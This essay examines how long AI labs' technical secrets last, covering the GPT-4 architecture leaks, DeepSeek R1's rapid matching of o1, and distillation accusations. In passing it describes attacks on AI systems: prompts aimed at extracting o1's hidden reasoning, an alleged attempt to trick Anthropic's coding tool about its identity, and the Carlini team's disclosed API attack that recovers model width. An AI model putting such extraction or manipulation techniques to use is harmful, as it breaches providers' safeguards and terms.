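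Mansfield treated this flow of information as a loss to the firms that produced it. Eric von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, suspected that firms were trading much of it. He interviewed managers at eleven American companies that made steel from scrap, and staff at all but one routinely exchanged proprietary know-how with other firms, sometimes with direct rivals. Engineers helped people who could return the favor later, and some firms trained competitors' workers free of charge. He included the one company that refused, Quanex, because others had mentioned it as an exception.

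Von Hippel uses a simple model to explain when firms share know-how. Let R be the profit a firm makes from a piece of know-how after sharing it, and ΔR the extra profit it would make by keeping it exclusive. If two firms each have one such piece, each ends up with 2R if both share and R + ΔR if neither does. Over repeated dealings, sharing is therefore more profitable when R is greater than ΔR. He thinks this holds for most know-how, because any competent firm could develop it independently with some time and money. Aerospace engineers told him that they normally exchanged information freely but stopped when a big government contract was coming up, because rivals would have no time to develop the know-how themselves and exclusivity was briefly worth more.

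Firms could keep a secret when they wanted to. One steel company kept a small improvement in rolling to itself for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton on a shape that no similar mill could make. It lost the advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

Published knowledge also travels slowly. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a study of citations in the American economy, found that the most common delay before one firm's scientific papers cited another's was 3.3 years, and 4.8 years for technology. These delays are much longer than Mansfield's because they include the time a rival takes to use what it learns. A rival may hear about a new method within a year and take several more to build something on it.

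### What predicts shelf life

| Secret | Owner had it | Others had it | Years | How the others got it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 | Independent discovery |
| Cocks's method | 1973 | 1977 | 4 | Independent discovery |
| Williamson's method | 1974 | 1976 | 2 | Independent discovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 | Independent discovery |
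| Meissen porcelain | 1710 | 1719 | 9 | Hired staff |
| Harshaw's 17-inch crystal | 1966 | 1970 | 4 | Former employees |

The physical processes in the table were much harder to describe than the ideas, but they did not last noticeably longer, because people who knew them changed employers. The cryptographers at GCHQ and IBM seem to have kept quiet, and their secrets lasted until outsiders had the same thought. A secret can end either way, so its expected life depends on both risks. If rivals discover an idea independently at a rate of a per year, and it leaks at a rate of b per year, and both rates stay constant, its average life in years is

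1 / (a + b)

If discovery takes four years on average, as with Cocks's method, and a leak occurs every 15 months, as in Flanders, then a is 0.25, b is 0.8, and the secret lasts about 11 months. Halving the leaks extends this to about 18 months, and stopping them extends it to four years. If rivals would instead find the idea in four months, as they may well have done with the training behind reasoning models, then a is 3, the secret lasts a little over three months with the leaks, and stopping them adds less than a month.

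Security is therefore most useful for ideas that outsiders are unlikely to have soon, such as IBM's, and of little use for ideas that several strong groups are already looking for. AI developers have more ideas of the second kind than IBM did, because their competitors run similar experiments on similar models, read the same papers and compete on the same tests. An AI method can also become obsolete before anyone else discovers or steals it, whereas public-key methods from the 1970s are still in use. Failed experiments may be an exception, since a rival cannot tell from a finished product which ideas its developer abandoned.

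Selling a product can shorten a secret's life by showing others that something is possible. Other cryptographers learned from Shamir's 1989 demonstration that a good attack on shortened DES existed. Murphy published the method the next year, though he was probably already working on it. GCHQ sold and announced nothing, so academics found its idea without any such hint.

An owner's opinion of an idea is a poor guide to how long it will stay secret. Ellis and his colleagues did not foresee what public-key cryptography would become, and there is no sign that they expected to lose their lead so quickly. Counting the outsiders working on the same problem would have given them a better warning. An AI developer can do something similar by asking new recruits which problems their previous teams thought were worth solving, as long as it doesn't ask for the solutions.

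## GPT-3 and GPT-4, and what outsiders worked out from public signals

When OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, few other groups were trying to build a language model as large as its 175 billion weights. OpenAI described the design, the data mixture and the main settings, but withheld the weights and the training code. For GPT-4, less than three years later, it withheld nearly all of this, so outsiders had to work from rumours, prices and other indirect evidence.

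### How long it took to match GPT-3

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities report he researched in 2022 with help from about 30 experts, Ben Cottier traced how the ability to build such models spread. DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper but did not publish it for another year, so anyone relying on publication dates would have put the gap at 19 months.

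Meta's OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, came out 23 months after the original. It scored about 2 percent below GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, just inside the limit Cottier had set for a successful replication. EleutherAI, an independent research group, also tried to copy GPT-3 but only got as far as a model with 20 billion weights.

Cottier concluded that compute was the main constraint on developers. He estimated that OpenAI spent about $12 million on GPT-3's final training run and $49 million on compute for the whole project, including trial and error. Meta spent about $1.7 million on its final run and $6 million on compute for its whole project. Newer chips, up to six times more efficient, account for part of Meta's lower costs. In a typical project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries.

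Expertise came next, though a larger budget could partly make up for having less of it. With about $10 million for compute, a developer could afford some failures and needed perhaps four people with two years' experience of training large models. With $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories would have had good enough staff and hardware.

Cottier estimated that the published settings saved people replicating GPT-3 about 8 percent of the compute, with a range of 1 to 20 percent. The Chinchilla finding, which DeepMind published in 2022, saved more, cutting the compute for a model as good as GPT-3 to about a third.

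Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers. According to Cottier, they had not realised how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably models improve with scale. Publishing GPT-3's results would have revealed this even if OpenAI had withheld every setting. He guessed that if OpenAI had published nothing, somebody else would have made the discovery about six months later (range 1 to 18 months). Many of his estimates have ranges this wide, and they come from a handful of similar cases. But even 18 months is much shorter than GCHQ's four-year lead on Cocks's method.

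He also gave a 70 percent chance that the leading developers would publish less in future.

### What OpenAI withheld in 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a transformer trained on public and licensed data and then tuned with human feedback. It leaves out the model's size, the hardware, the compute, the make-up of the data and the training method, citing competition and safety. Researchers who had built the model spoke to Fortune (2023) only in general terms and would not say how many chips they used.

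They did reveal that they could predict the result of a very large run from small ones. They fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the model's error in predicting the next token, C is the compute, and c is the error that remains no matter how much compute is used. The exponent b is negative, so the error falls as compute grows. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the curve accurately predicted its final error. A competitor could learn from this that trials using little compute are a reliable way to choose a design, if the training software behaves the same way at every scale. OpenAI didn't explain how it had made its software do so.

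### The reports of 2023

Outsiders began guessing at GPT-4's design before its release. In January 2023 Dylan Patel, who runs the chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, outlined the architecture and argued that dense models, which use every weight for every token, were becoming too expensive to scale up. In March, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) put GPT-4's size at 1 trillion weights without giving a source.

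*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) speculated, based on published scaling rules, that GPT-4 was closer to a mixture-of-experts than to a dense model. Under those rules, a dense model of the size the paper considered would have needed about 28 trillion tokens of text, 60 times what was available for GPT-3.

In June the hacker and entrepreneur George Hotz said that GPT-4 had eight experts of 220 billion weights each. On 10 July *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) gave a much fuller account based on unnamed sources. Most of it was for paying subscribers, but copies were on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin by the next day. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarised its claims that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion weights in 120 layers,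 with 16 experts of about 111 billion weights each and two in use at a time, and was trained on 13 trillion tokens at a cost of about $63 million.

The two accounts differ on the number and size of the experts but give almost the same total: 8 × 220 billion is 1.76 trillion weights, and 16 × 111 billion is 1.776 trillion. Two of the 111-billion-weight experts together have 222 billion weights, nearly the size of one of Hotz's, so his version may be a garbled form of the same information, in which case it isn't independent support.

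Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the AI programming tool PyTorch, replied to Hotz that he might have heard the same thing. He guessed that such information gets "passed around but no one wants to say it out loud". So some of OpenAI's competitors had probably heard about the design before the public did.

### How well the reports have held up

The Decoder found no statement from OpenAI on the rumours. The best later evidence comes from Nvidia, which supplies OpenAI's chips. In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion weights, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Insights from NVIDIA's GTC Conference 2024*, which raised the possibility that this was a slip of the tongue. Nvidia also published speed tests on a model it called "GPT-MoE-1.8T", without mentioning OpenAI. Many people took this model to be GPT-4, according to Windows Report's *The 1.8T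 (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024).

Nvidia was in a position to know, but it could also have taken the figure from the July report. The total and the general design are probably right, but there is much less evidence for the number of experts and the data figures.

Google had released an open mixture-of-experts model, the Switch Transformer, in 2021, before GPT-4. In August 2023 the software developer Simon Willison (2023) described the first open imitation he had seen of GPT-4's rumoured design, which used small add-ons to an existing model in place of full experts. According to *Got You*, an online account of the period, the French company Mistral was the first to make the design work at scale after the leak. It released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023, five months after the July report.

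Mistral may have been working on the mixture-of-experts design anyway. Meta, which could read the same reports, kept Llama 3 dense in 2024 because it thought a dense model would be more stable to train, and switched only with Llama 4 in 2025. By late 2025, the ten highest-ranked open models on one independent leaderboard were all mixtures of experts, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, according to Nvidia's *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models*.

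### Speed and price

Patel and Wong also made an argument that anyone could check. To produce one token, the chips running a dense model must read every weight from memory. At 33 tokens a second, enough for a very fast reader, the chips would have to read 33 trillion bytes a second for a model with a trillion one-byte weights. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can read about 27 trillion. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on an older chip, for 6 cents per 1,000 tokens, so Patel and Wong concluded that GPT-4 used only some of its weights for each token.

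This assumes the model has a trillion weights. A dense model with 200 billion weights would have been just as fast, so speed puts only a rough limit on how many weights are in use at one time. The limit is rough because speculative decoding, which uses a small model to draft text, makes a large model look smaller than it is. Price is a weaker clue, since a company may sell at a loss to win customers or charge far more than its costs.

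### Credits, system cards, job advertisements and patents

The GPT-4 report lists its contributors by task. The long-context team had a lead for "attention architecture", which suggests that handling long documents required changes to the attention mechanism. The report also credits 23 people with "training run babysitting", a sign that the main run needed a lot of manual oversight. None of the job titles mentions a mixture of experts. The list is perhaps most useful to recruiters, because it shows who worked on what.

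System cards, in which developers report safety tests, can reveal when a model was trained and what components a system has. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 disclosed that training finished in August 2022, seven months before release, so OpenAI was further ahead than its launch dates suggested. The card for GPT-5, in August 2025, described a router that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model.

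A job advertisement has to describe the work well enough to attract people who can do it. If a company suddenly advertises for engineers who can move training to another manufacturer's chips, competitors can guess what it is planning. But advertisements are vague, and they tend to show what a company lacks more than what it has discovered.

Patents give the most technical detail but arrive too late to be much use. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing, and applicants who file only in the US can ask to keep it unpublished until the patent is granted. By then, most methods that give a 2x gain have lost their advantage.

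### Estimating training compute

Outsiders often want to know how much compute a model took, because they need that figure to judge how good its developer's methods are. A common estimate for pretraining is

compute ≈ 6 × (weights used per token) × (training tokens)

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For GPT-3, 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens give 3.15 × 10^23 operations, almost exactly the figure in OpenAI's paper. For GPT-4, the leaked figures of 222 billion active weights and 13 trillion tokens give 1.7 × 10^25, about 55 times as many. This leaves out the weights outside the experts, so the true ratio would be somewhat higher. Patel and Wong put OpenAI's target at 100 times GPT-3's total.

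Outsiders can also estimate compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the running time and the share of that speed they achieve. Companies sometimes announce the size of a data centre, and power connections and satellite pictures provide further clues. The achieved share is usually a guess, though, and a large data centre rarely spends all its time on one model.

Both routes became harder once developers started to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for solving tasks. Developers seldom publish token counts for this kind of training. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months before GPT-5. Epoch had to rely on indirect evidence, such as GPT-5's price and speed and what OpenAI had disclosed about its reinforcement learning.

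A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose pretraining uses compute P and reinforcement learning uses r times as much, so the total is P × (1 + r). If r could be anything from 0.1 to 2, the total is between 1.1P and 3P. If the estimate of P could also be wrong by a factor of two either way, the highest total is about 11 times the lowest.

Epoch AI's ranking of the two models could still be correct despite an error of that size if GPT-4.5 was much larger than the other model. But the error would make an estimate of OpenAI's compute multiplier unreliable, because a factor of 11 equals more than two years of progress at a threefold gain per year. The same uncertainty makes the multipliers that Mertens and colleagues calculated for OpenAI and Anthropic less reliable.

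### Measuring a model through its own interface

Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, and colleagues got a much more precise result in 2024. They used OpenAI's paid API to measure a model's width, the number of values it carries for each token from layer to layer.

A model's last step turns those values into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. Because there are far fewer values than tokens, the scores cannot vary independently. Suppose a model had a width of two and a vocabulary of three, and its scores always took the form x, y and x + y. Someone who collected enough answers would notice that any two scores determine the third, and would conclude that the width was two. The same reasoning works on a real model with a few thousand values, given enough questions.

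The researchers found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two of OpenAI's older models, and recovered the whole final layer of each for less than $20. They also measured the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, but left it out of their paper. In the same week, a group at the University of Southern California published its own estimate of that model's width, 4,096.

Carlini and colleagues had warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. OpenAI stopped customers from combining two features that together exposed the full list of scores, which made the interface slightly less convenient for honest customers. The companies could not make the widths secret again, but a width alone doesn't reveal a model's size. A width of 4,096 could belong to a small dense model or a much larger mixture-of-experts.

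### Secrets that leave no outside trace

Outsiders did best at inferring features that affect how a model runs. Training data is much harder to infer. Even the July 2023 leak, which was detailed about layers and chips, was speculative about whether OpenAI had used Twitter, Reddit, YouTube or textbooks. Competitors can imitate some effects of good data by distillation, but this doesn't reveal the filters or proportions used in the training data.

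Many savings in training are also invisible to users. They cannot tell whether a developer reached a given quality in one run or five, which designs it abandoned, or how it kept tokens from concentrating in a few experts. Outsiders have even less to study when a company uses a model only internally, apart from the chips it occupies and whatever its users accidentally reveal.

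## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, a training method matched in four months

Before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, outsiders had only rumours about how it worked. The secret was how OpenAI trained the model to write out its reasoning, sometimes for many thousands of words, before answering. OpenAI gave the model problems whose answers a computer could check, rewarded it for correct answers, and repeated this on a very large scale. It released a first version, o1-preview, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which performed almost as well as o1, along with the model's weights and an account of how it was trained.

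### From Q* to R1

In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). Unnamed sources said its model could solve mathematics problems at about the level of a schoolchild, and that some researchers considered this a breakthrough. Nobody described the method. Many outsiders guessed from the name that it combined Q-learning, an old reinforcement learning technique, with A*, an algorithm for finding the shortest path. Competitors therefore learned that OpenAI was excited about mathematics, but the leak may have misled them about the reason.

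OpenAI revealed more when it released o1-preview ten months later. It said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and that test scores rose both with more of this training and with more time to think. It withheld the algorithm, the training problems and the model's raw reasoning. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning, and OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason. Customers paid for the hidden reasoning by the token, so they could tell how long it was.

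DeepSeek previewed a smaller reasoning model in November 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview, and released R1 in January 2025. That month, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a paper on its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which tracks models on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, though it did not fully catch up with the closed ones.

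Others reproduced parts of the method within weeks. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a small model in this way to solve an arithmetic puzzle for about $30. By May, *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025), which proposes another training algorithm, cited several open projects, including Logic-RL and DAPO. *RLVE* (2025) cites another, DeepScaleR, whose title claims that a model with only 1.5 billion weights surpassed o1-preview. That model had a head start because it began as a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

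### The recipe that DeepSeek published

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained, and skipped the usual stage of training the model on good answers written by people. They gave it problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic. A simple program rewarded the model when its final answer matched the known one or its code passed test cases, and also for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

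The algorithm, called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), works on groups of answers. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and each answer i gets a reward r_i. Its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, it gets +3.87. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The problems therefore have to be ones the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

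At each of 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek's model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer without anyone telling it to write more, and it began to go back and check its work. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning.

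R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and its reasoning was hard to follow, so Guo and colleagues trained R1 in four more stages and reported scores after each. The table shows two of these scores, one on AIME and one on ArenaHard, which tests how well a model answers difficult requests from users.

| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 77.9 | 53.6 |
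| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning | 59.0 | 77.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with a reward for sticking to one language | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on the best reasoning answers mixed with ordinary tasks | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on all kinds of tasks | 79.8 | 92.3 |

Most of the readable examples in the first stage came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept the answers that were correct and legible, and had people and its own V3 model rewrite them in a more natural style. The third stage used about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). In the last stage, DeepSeek used models trained to judge helpfulness and safety, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because a model trained against these judges for longer learns to exploit their mistakes.

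R1-Zero therefore already had most of the mathematical ability. The other stages reduced it and then restored it, while making the model much better to talk to. Many models now exceed R1's scores, which are only of historical interest. R1 also had less practical effect than its fame suggests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) even claims that nobody used it for economically valuable work, unlike the open models of 2026.

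Some of the paper's most useful details are small enough that an employee could have passed them on in a text message. One is the clip ratio, a setting in GRPO that limits how strongly training can push the model towards an answer in one update. Earlier work of this kind usually set it to about 0.2, so the push stopped once an answer had become 1.2 times as likely. DeepSeek set it to 10, which raises the limit to 11 times. Guo and colleagues call the setting crucial, because a low value discards much of what the model could learn and a high one can make training unstable.

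The paper's first version also described two approaches that had failed for DeepSeek, rewarding each step of the reasoning separately and using a tree search like the one in programs that play Go. Both were popular guesses about how Q* worked, so reporting the failures may have saved other developers a good deal of compute.

### What DeepSeek had published before o1

DeepSeek described GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, in a paper on a language model for mathematics with 7 billion weights. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents GRPO as a version of PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO removes the second model and compares answers with each other instead. Training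 with GRPO raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. At least eight of the paper's eleven authors were later core contributors to R1.

Shao and colleagues also described in detail how they collected their data. They trained a classifier on a small collection of mathematical web pages and used it to find similar pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They added pages the classifier had missed and repeated the process until a fourth round found almost nothing new, which gave them 120 billion tokens. They also compared rewarding only the final answer with rewarding each step, one of the choices that mattered for R1.

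The reported gain from training was five points in the February 2024 paper and 62 points, on a different test, in the R1 paper. GRPO itself was probably not decisive. In a comparison on a small model, Guo and colleagues found that PPO did much worse than GRPO at its default settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that the February 2024 model learned from a trained reward model, whereas R1-Zero learned only from rules that marked answers right or wrong. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek also had a much stronger base model, with 671 billion weights, and it trained for far longer.

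DeepSeek could not have run the final version of the experiment much earlier, because it released V3 only in December 2024. The four-month gap therefore seems to reflect the wait for a suitable model more than the time the idea took to spread.

### Independent discovery, a hint or copying

The case for independent discovery rests on this earlier work. DeepSeek had the algorithm, the data methods and the people before o1 existed, and it released its preview so soon after o1 that it had probably already started work. Moonshot published its own version in the same month as R1, which looks like one of Merton's multiple discoveries. But both companies had seen o1. DeepSeek had published GRPO seven months before o1-preview without releasing a reasoning model, and as far as the public record shows, nobody outside OpenAI had trained a model like o1 by the time o1-preview came out.

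OpenAI's announcement gave other developers a strong hint, much as GPT-3 had in 2020. In the summer of 2024, a company deciding how to use its chips could not be sure that long reinforcement learning runs would work well, and several more elaborate approaches looked at least as promising. After September, it knew that this simpler approach worked at a large scale and that results improved as models reasoned for longer. The first version of the R1 paper credited o1 as the first to improve results by lengthening a model's reasoning.

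DeepSeek could act on the hint quickly because its own earlier work had already solved most of the technical problems. A company without that experience would presumably have taken longer. OpenAI could have protected the idea for longer only by not selling the model or by saying less about it. Saying less would have helped only a little, since customers could see that the model was slow and unusually good at mathematics, and that they were being charged for hidden tokens.

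The third explanation is distillation from OpenAI's models. This is a poor explanation of how DeepSeek learned the method, because o1's answers do not reveal how OpenAI trained it. Copying o1's reasoning would also have been difficult while OpenAI hid the full text, although some users tried to extract it with prompts. But distillation could explain part of R1's performance. R1-Zero learned from its own attempts, so it could improve only on problems that V3-Base already solved sometimes. If V3-Base had learned good reasoning from another company's models, reinforcement learning would have had more correct attempts to reinforce.

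The replications only partly settle this. They showed that the recipe improves models without further help from OpenAI, so DeepSeek did not need to copy o1's reasoning to get long chains of thought. But most early replications started from Alibaba's Qwen models, whose training data Alibaba has not released. If those models had also learned from American ones, the replications would share whatever advantage DeepSeek had. A better test would start from a base model trained on data that anyone can inspect and that contains nothing written by a language model, which is increasingly hard to ensure with text from the web.

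### OpenAI's charge and DeepSeek's answer

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation soon after R1 came out. *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft banned accounts and investigated DeepSeek in early 2025. OpenAI has not published logs showing what the accounts asked for or whether the answers were used to train V3 or R1.

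DeepSeek answered in an appendix to the revised R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. Guo and colleagues say they trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. They concede that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. They say they did not deliberately include such answers in the last phase of pretraining. DeepSeek also told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

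Both claims could be true. Someone at DeepSeek could have collected many answers from OpenAI's models and used them for tests, for another model or not at all. The account bans show that OpenAI suspected something, but not what happened to the data. DeepSeek's statement is equally hard to check, because the company released R1's weights but not its training data, and peer reviewers do not inspect a company's servers. Tests of R1 itself cannot easily settle the question either, because a model trained on millions of web pages full of ChatGPT's answers might behave much like one trained on answers bought directly from OpenAI.

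### The accusations of 2026

In a February 2026 letter to a committee of the House of Representatives, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI also said that Chinese companies had moved from extracting chains of thought to more elaborate pipelines, which combine synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences, and that they had used third-party services to get around its restrictions.

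Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, or roughly 670 per account, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and usage patterns unlike those of normal customers, and that the requests concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the companies' gains "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but Anthropic could not say precisely how large they were. The three companies had not answered Fox's questions by publication.

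Anthropic's evidence is more specific than OpenAI's was in 2025, though it still comes from a competitor. Anthropic described distillation itself as a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models, and objected to the false accounts and broken terms of service. Chinese companies are not the only ones to train on competitors' outputs. Moon reports that Elon Musk has admitted that his company xAI did so with OpenAI's models, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

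The American government took up the accusation on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They say these companies took billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They describe a grey market of resellers, known as transfer stations, that hide where requests come from. They also say MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

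The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of the twelve, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1's release in January 2025. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late September, after the stated period. Later versions of V3 and R1 could have used some of these models, since DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025. The list includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available before R1's release, but not o1. The advisory therefore supports a general claim that DeepSeek used the outputs of American models to train its own, but it gives no evidence that DeepSeek copied o1's reasoning.

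The charges against Moonshot start in mid-2025, several months after Kimi k1.5, so they don't cover how Moonshot trained its first reasoning model. They are more serious for later models. The agencies say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Oddly, the list of models Moonshot allegedly distilled also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

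The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find with each other and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers could work, since a student model trained on them would learn the errors, but honest customers mistaken for distillers would also get wrong answers. None of these measures would stop a developer from buying records of conversations that other people have had through legitimate accounts, a route that Tom's Hardware describes as harder to close.

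China has rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI. In October, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reported that Anthropic now attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese developers, but that neither its figures nor the advisory measured how much distillation had contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. In any case, a ban on distillation would do little to keep methods secret. It would slow followers' efforts to match a model's abilities, but they could still work out for themselves how its developer had achieved them.

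### How far behind open-weight models are

Commentators often use the lag between closed and open-weight models to measure how fast ideas spread. Epoch AI calculated this lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using a score that combines many benchmarks. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The lag was six months when Epoch AI required the open model to score strictly higher than the older closed model.

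Kimi K2.6 shows why the answer depends on such choices. Moonshot released the open-weight model on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Among closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 eight months earlier, in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, in November. These differences in score are well within the margin of error.

The true gap is probably larger than four months. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so Epoch AI suspects that their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared private and public tests and concluded that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, as of October 2026, and about seven months in working out from photographs how to assemble furniture.

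Even a perfectly measured lag would not show how long methods stay secret, because the lag also depends on compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, and speculatively estimates 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, about eleven times as many. A developer with so much less compute may know every method OpenAI uses and still need months of further improvements to match GPT-5. Distillation, by contrast, shortens the lag.

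Release decisions can change the measured lag by months even when nobody's knowledge changes. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024 but did not sell access to it until 16 April 2025. Counting from the sale gives a lag nearly four months shorter than counting from the announcement, and OpenAI had the model for some time before either date. Among the followers, Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but offered Qwen3-Max only as a paid service, so the open-weight lag is not the same as China's lag.

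Measuring how fast an idea spreads requires knowing when each company first got it to work, which companies rarely disclose. OpenAI may have had an early version of the method behind o1 when the reports about Q* appeared in November 2023, and DeepSeek had something that worked by the time of its preview a year later. The gap could be about a year, longer if OpenAI started well before the reports, or only a few months if DeepSeek had the method working in the summer of 2024 and was waiting for a better base model.

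## Need-to-know inside AI companies, in practice and in RAND's five levels

OpenAI's rivals matched o1 within months, although OpenAI had kept most of its staff out of the project. By then several AI companies had begun to apply need-to-know, the rule that a person gets information only if their task requires it. Outsiders learn about these rules from company statements, which are brief and hard to check, and from employees who talk to reporters, usually anonymously and often because the rules annoy or worry them.

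### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In August 2023, a few weeks after the detailed reports of GPT-4's design, Dario Amodei described Anthropic's need-to-know rule to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said Anthropic told people about a compute multiplier only if they needed to know about it, so very few employees could leak all the multipliers, though more could leak one. He compared this to how intelligence agencies work and gave no further details because they might help an adversary.

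Nevo's illustrative figure of a 98 percent chance that any one employee stays honest gives a rough idea of what such a rule can do. If a company has ten multipliers and 200 people know all of them, at least one person will almost certainly leak the whole set. If a different group of 20 people knows each multiplier, the chance that a particular one leaks is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 percent. Something still leaks almost every time, but a thief gets a third of the multipliers on average instead of all ten. The weak point is the few people who know everything, since ten of them would add an 18 percent chance of losing all ten multipliers at once.

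The Financial Times revealed OpenAI's need-to-know system in July 2025, citing "several people close to" the company, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. Staff called the system tenting. Employees could see a project's code and data only after the company had "read them in". While OpenAI was developing o1 under the codename Strawberry, only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared offices, according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. OpenAI also kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet, blocked unapproved outside connections, and put fingerprint scanners on some doors.

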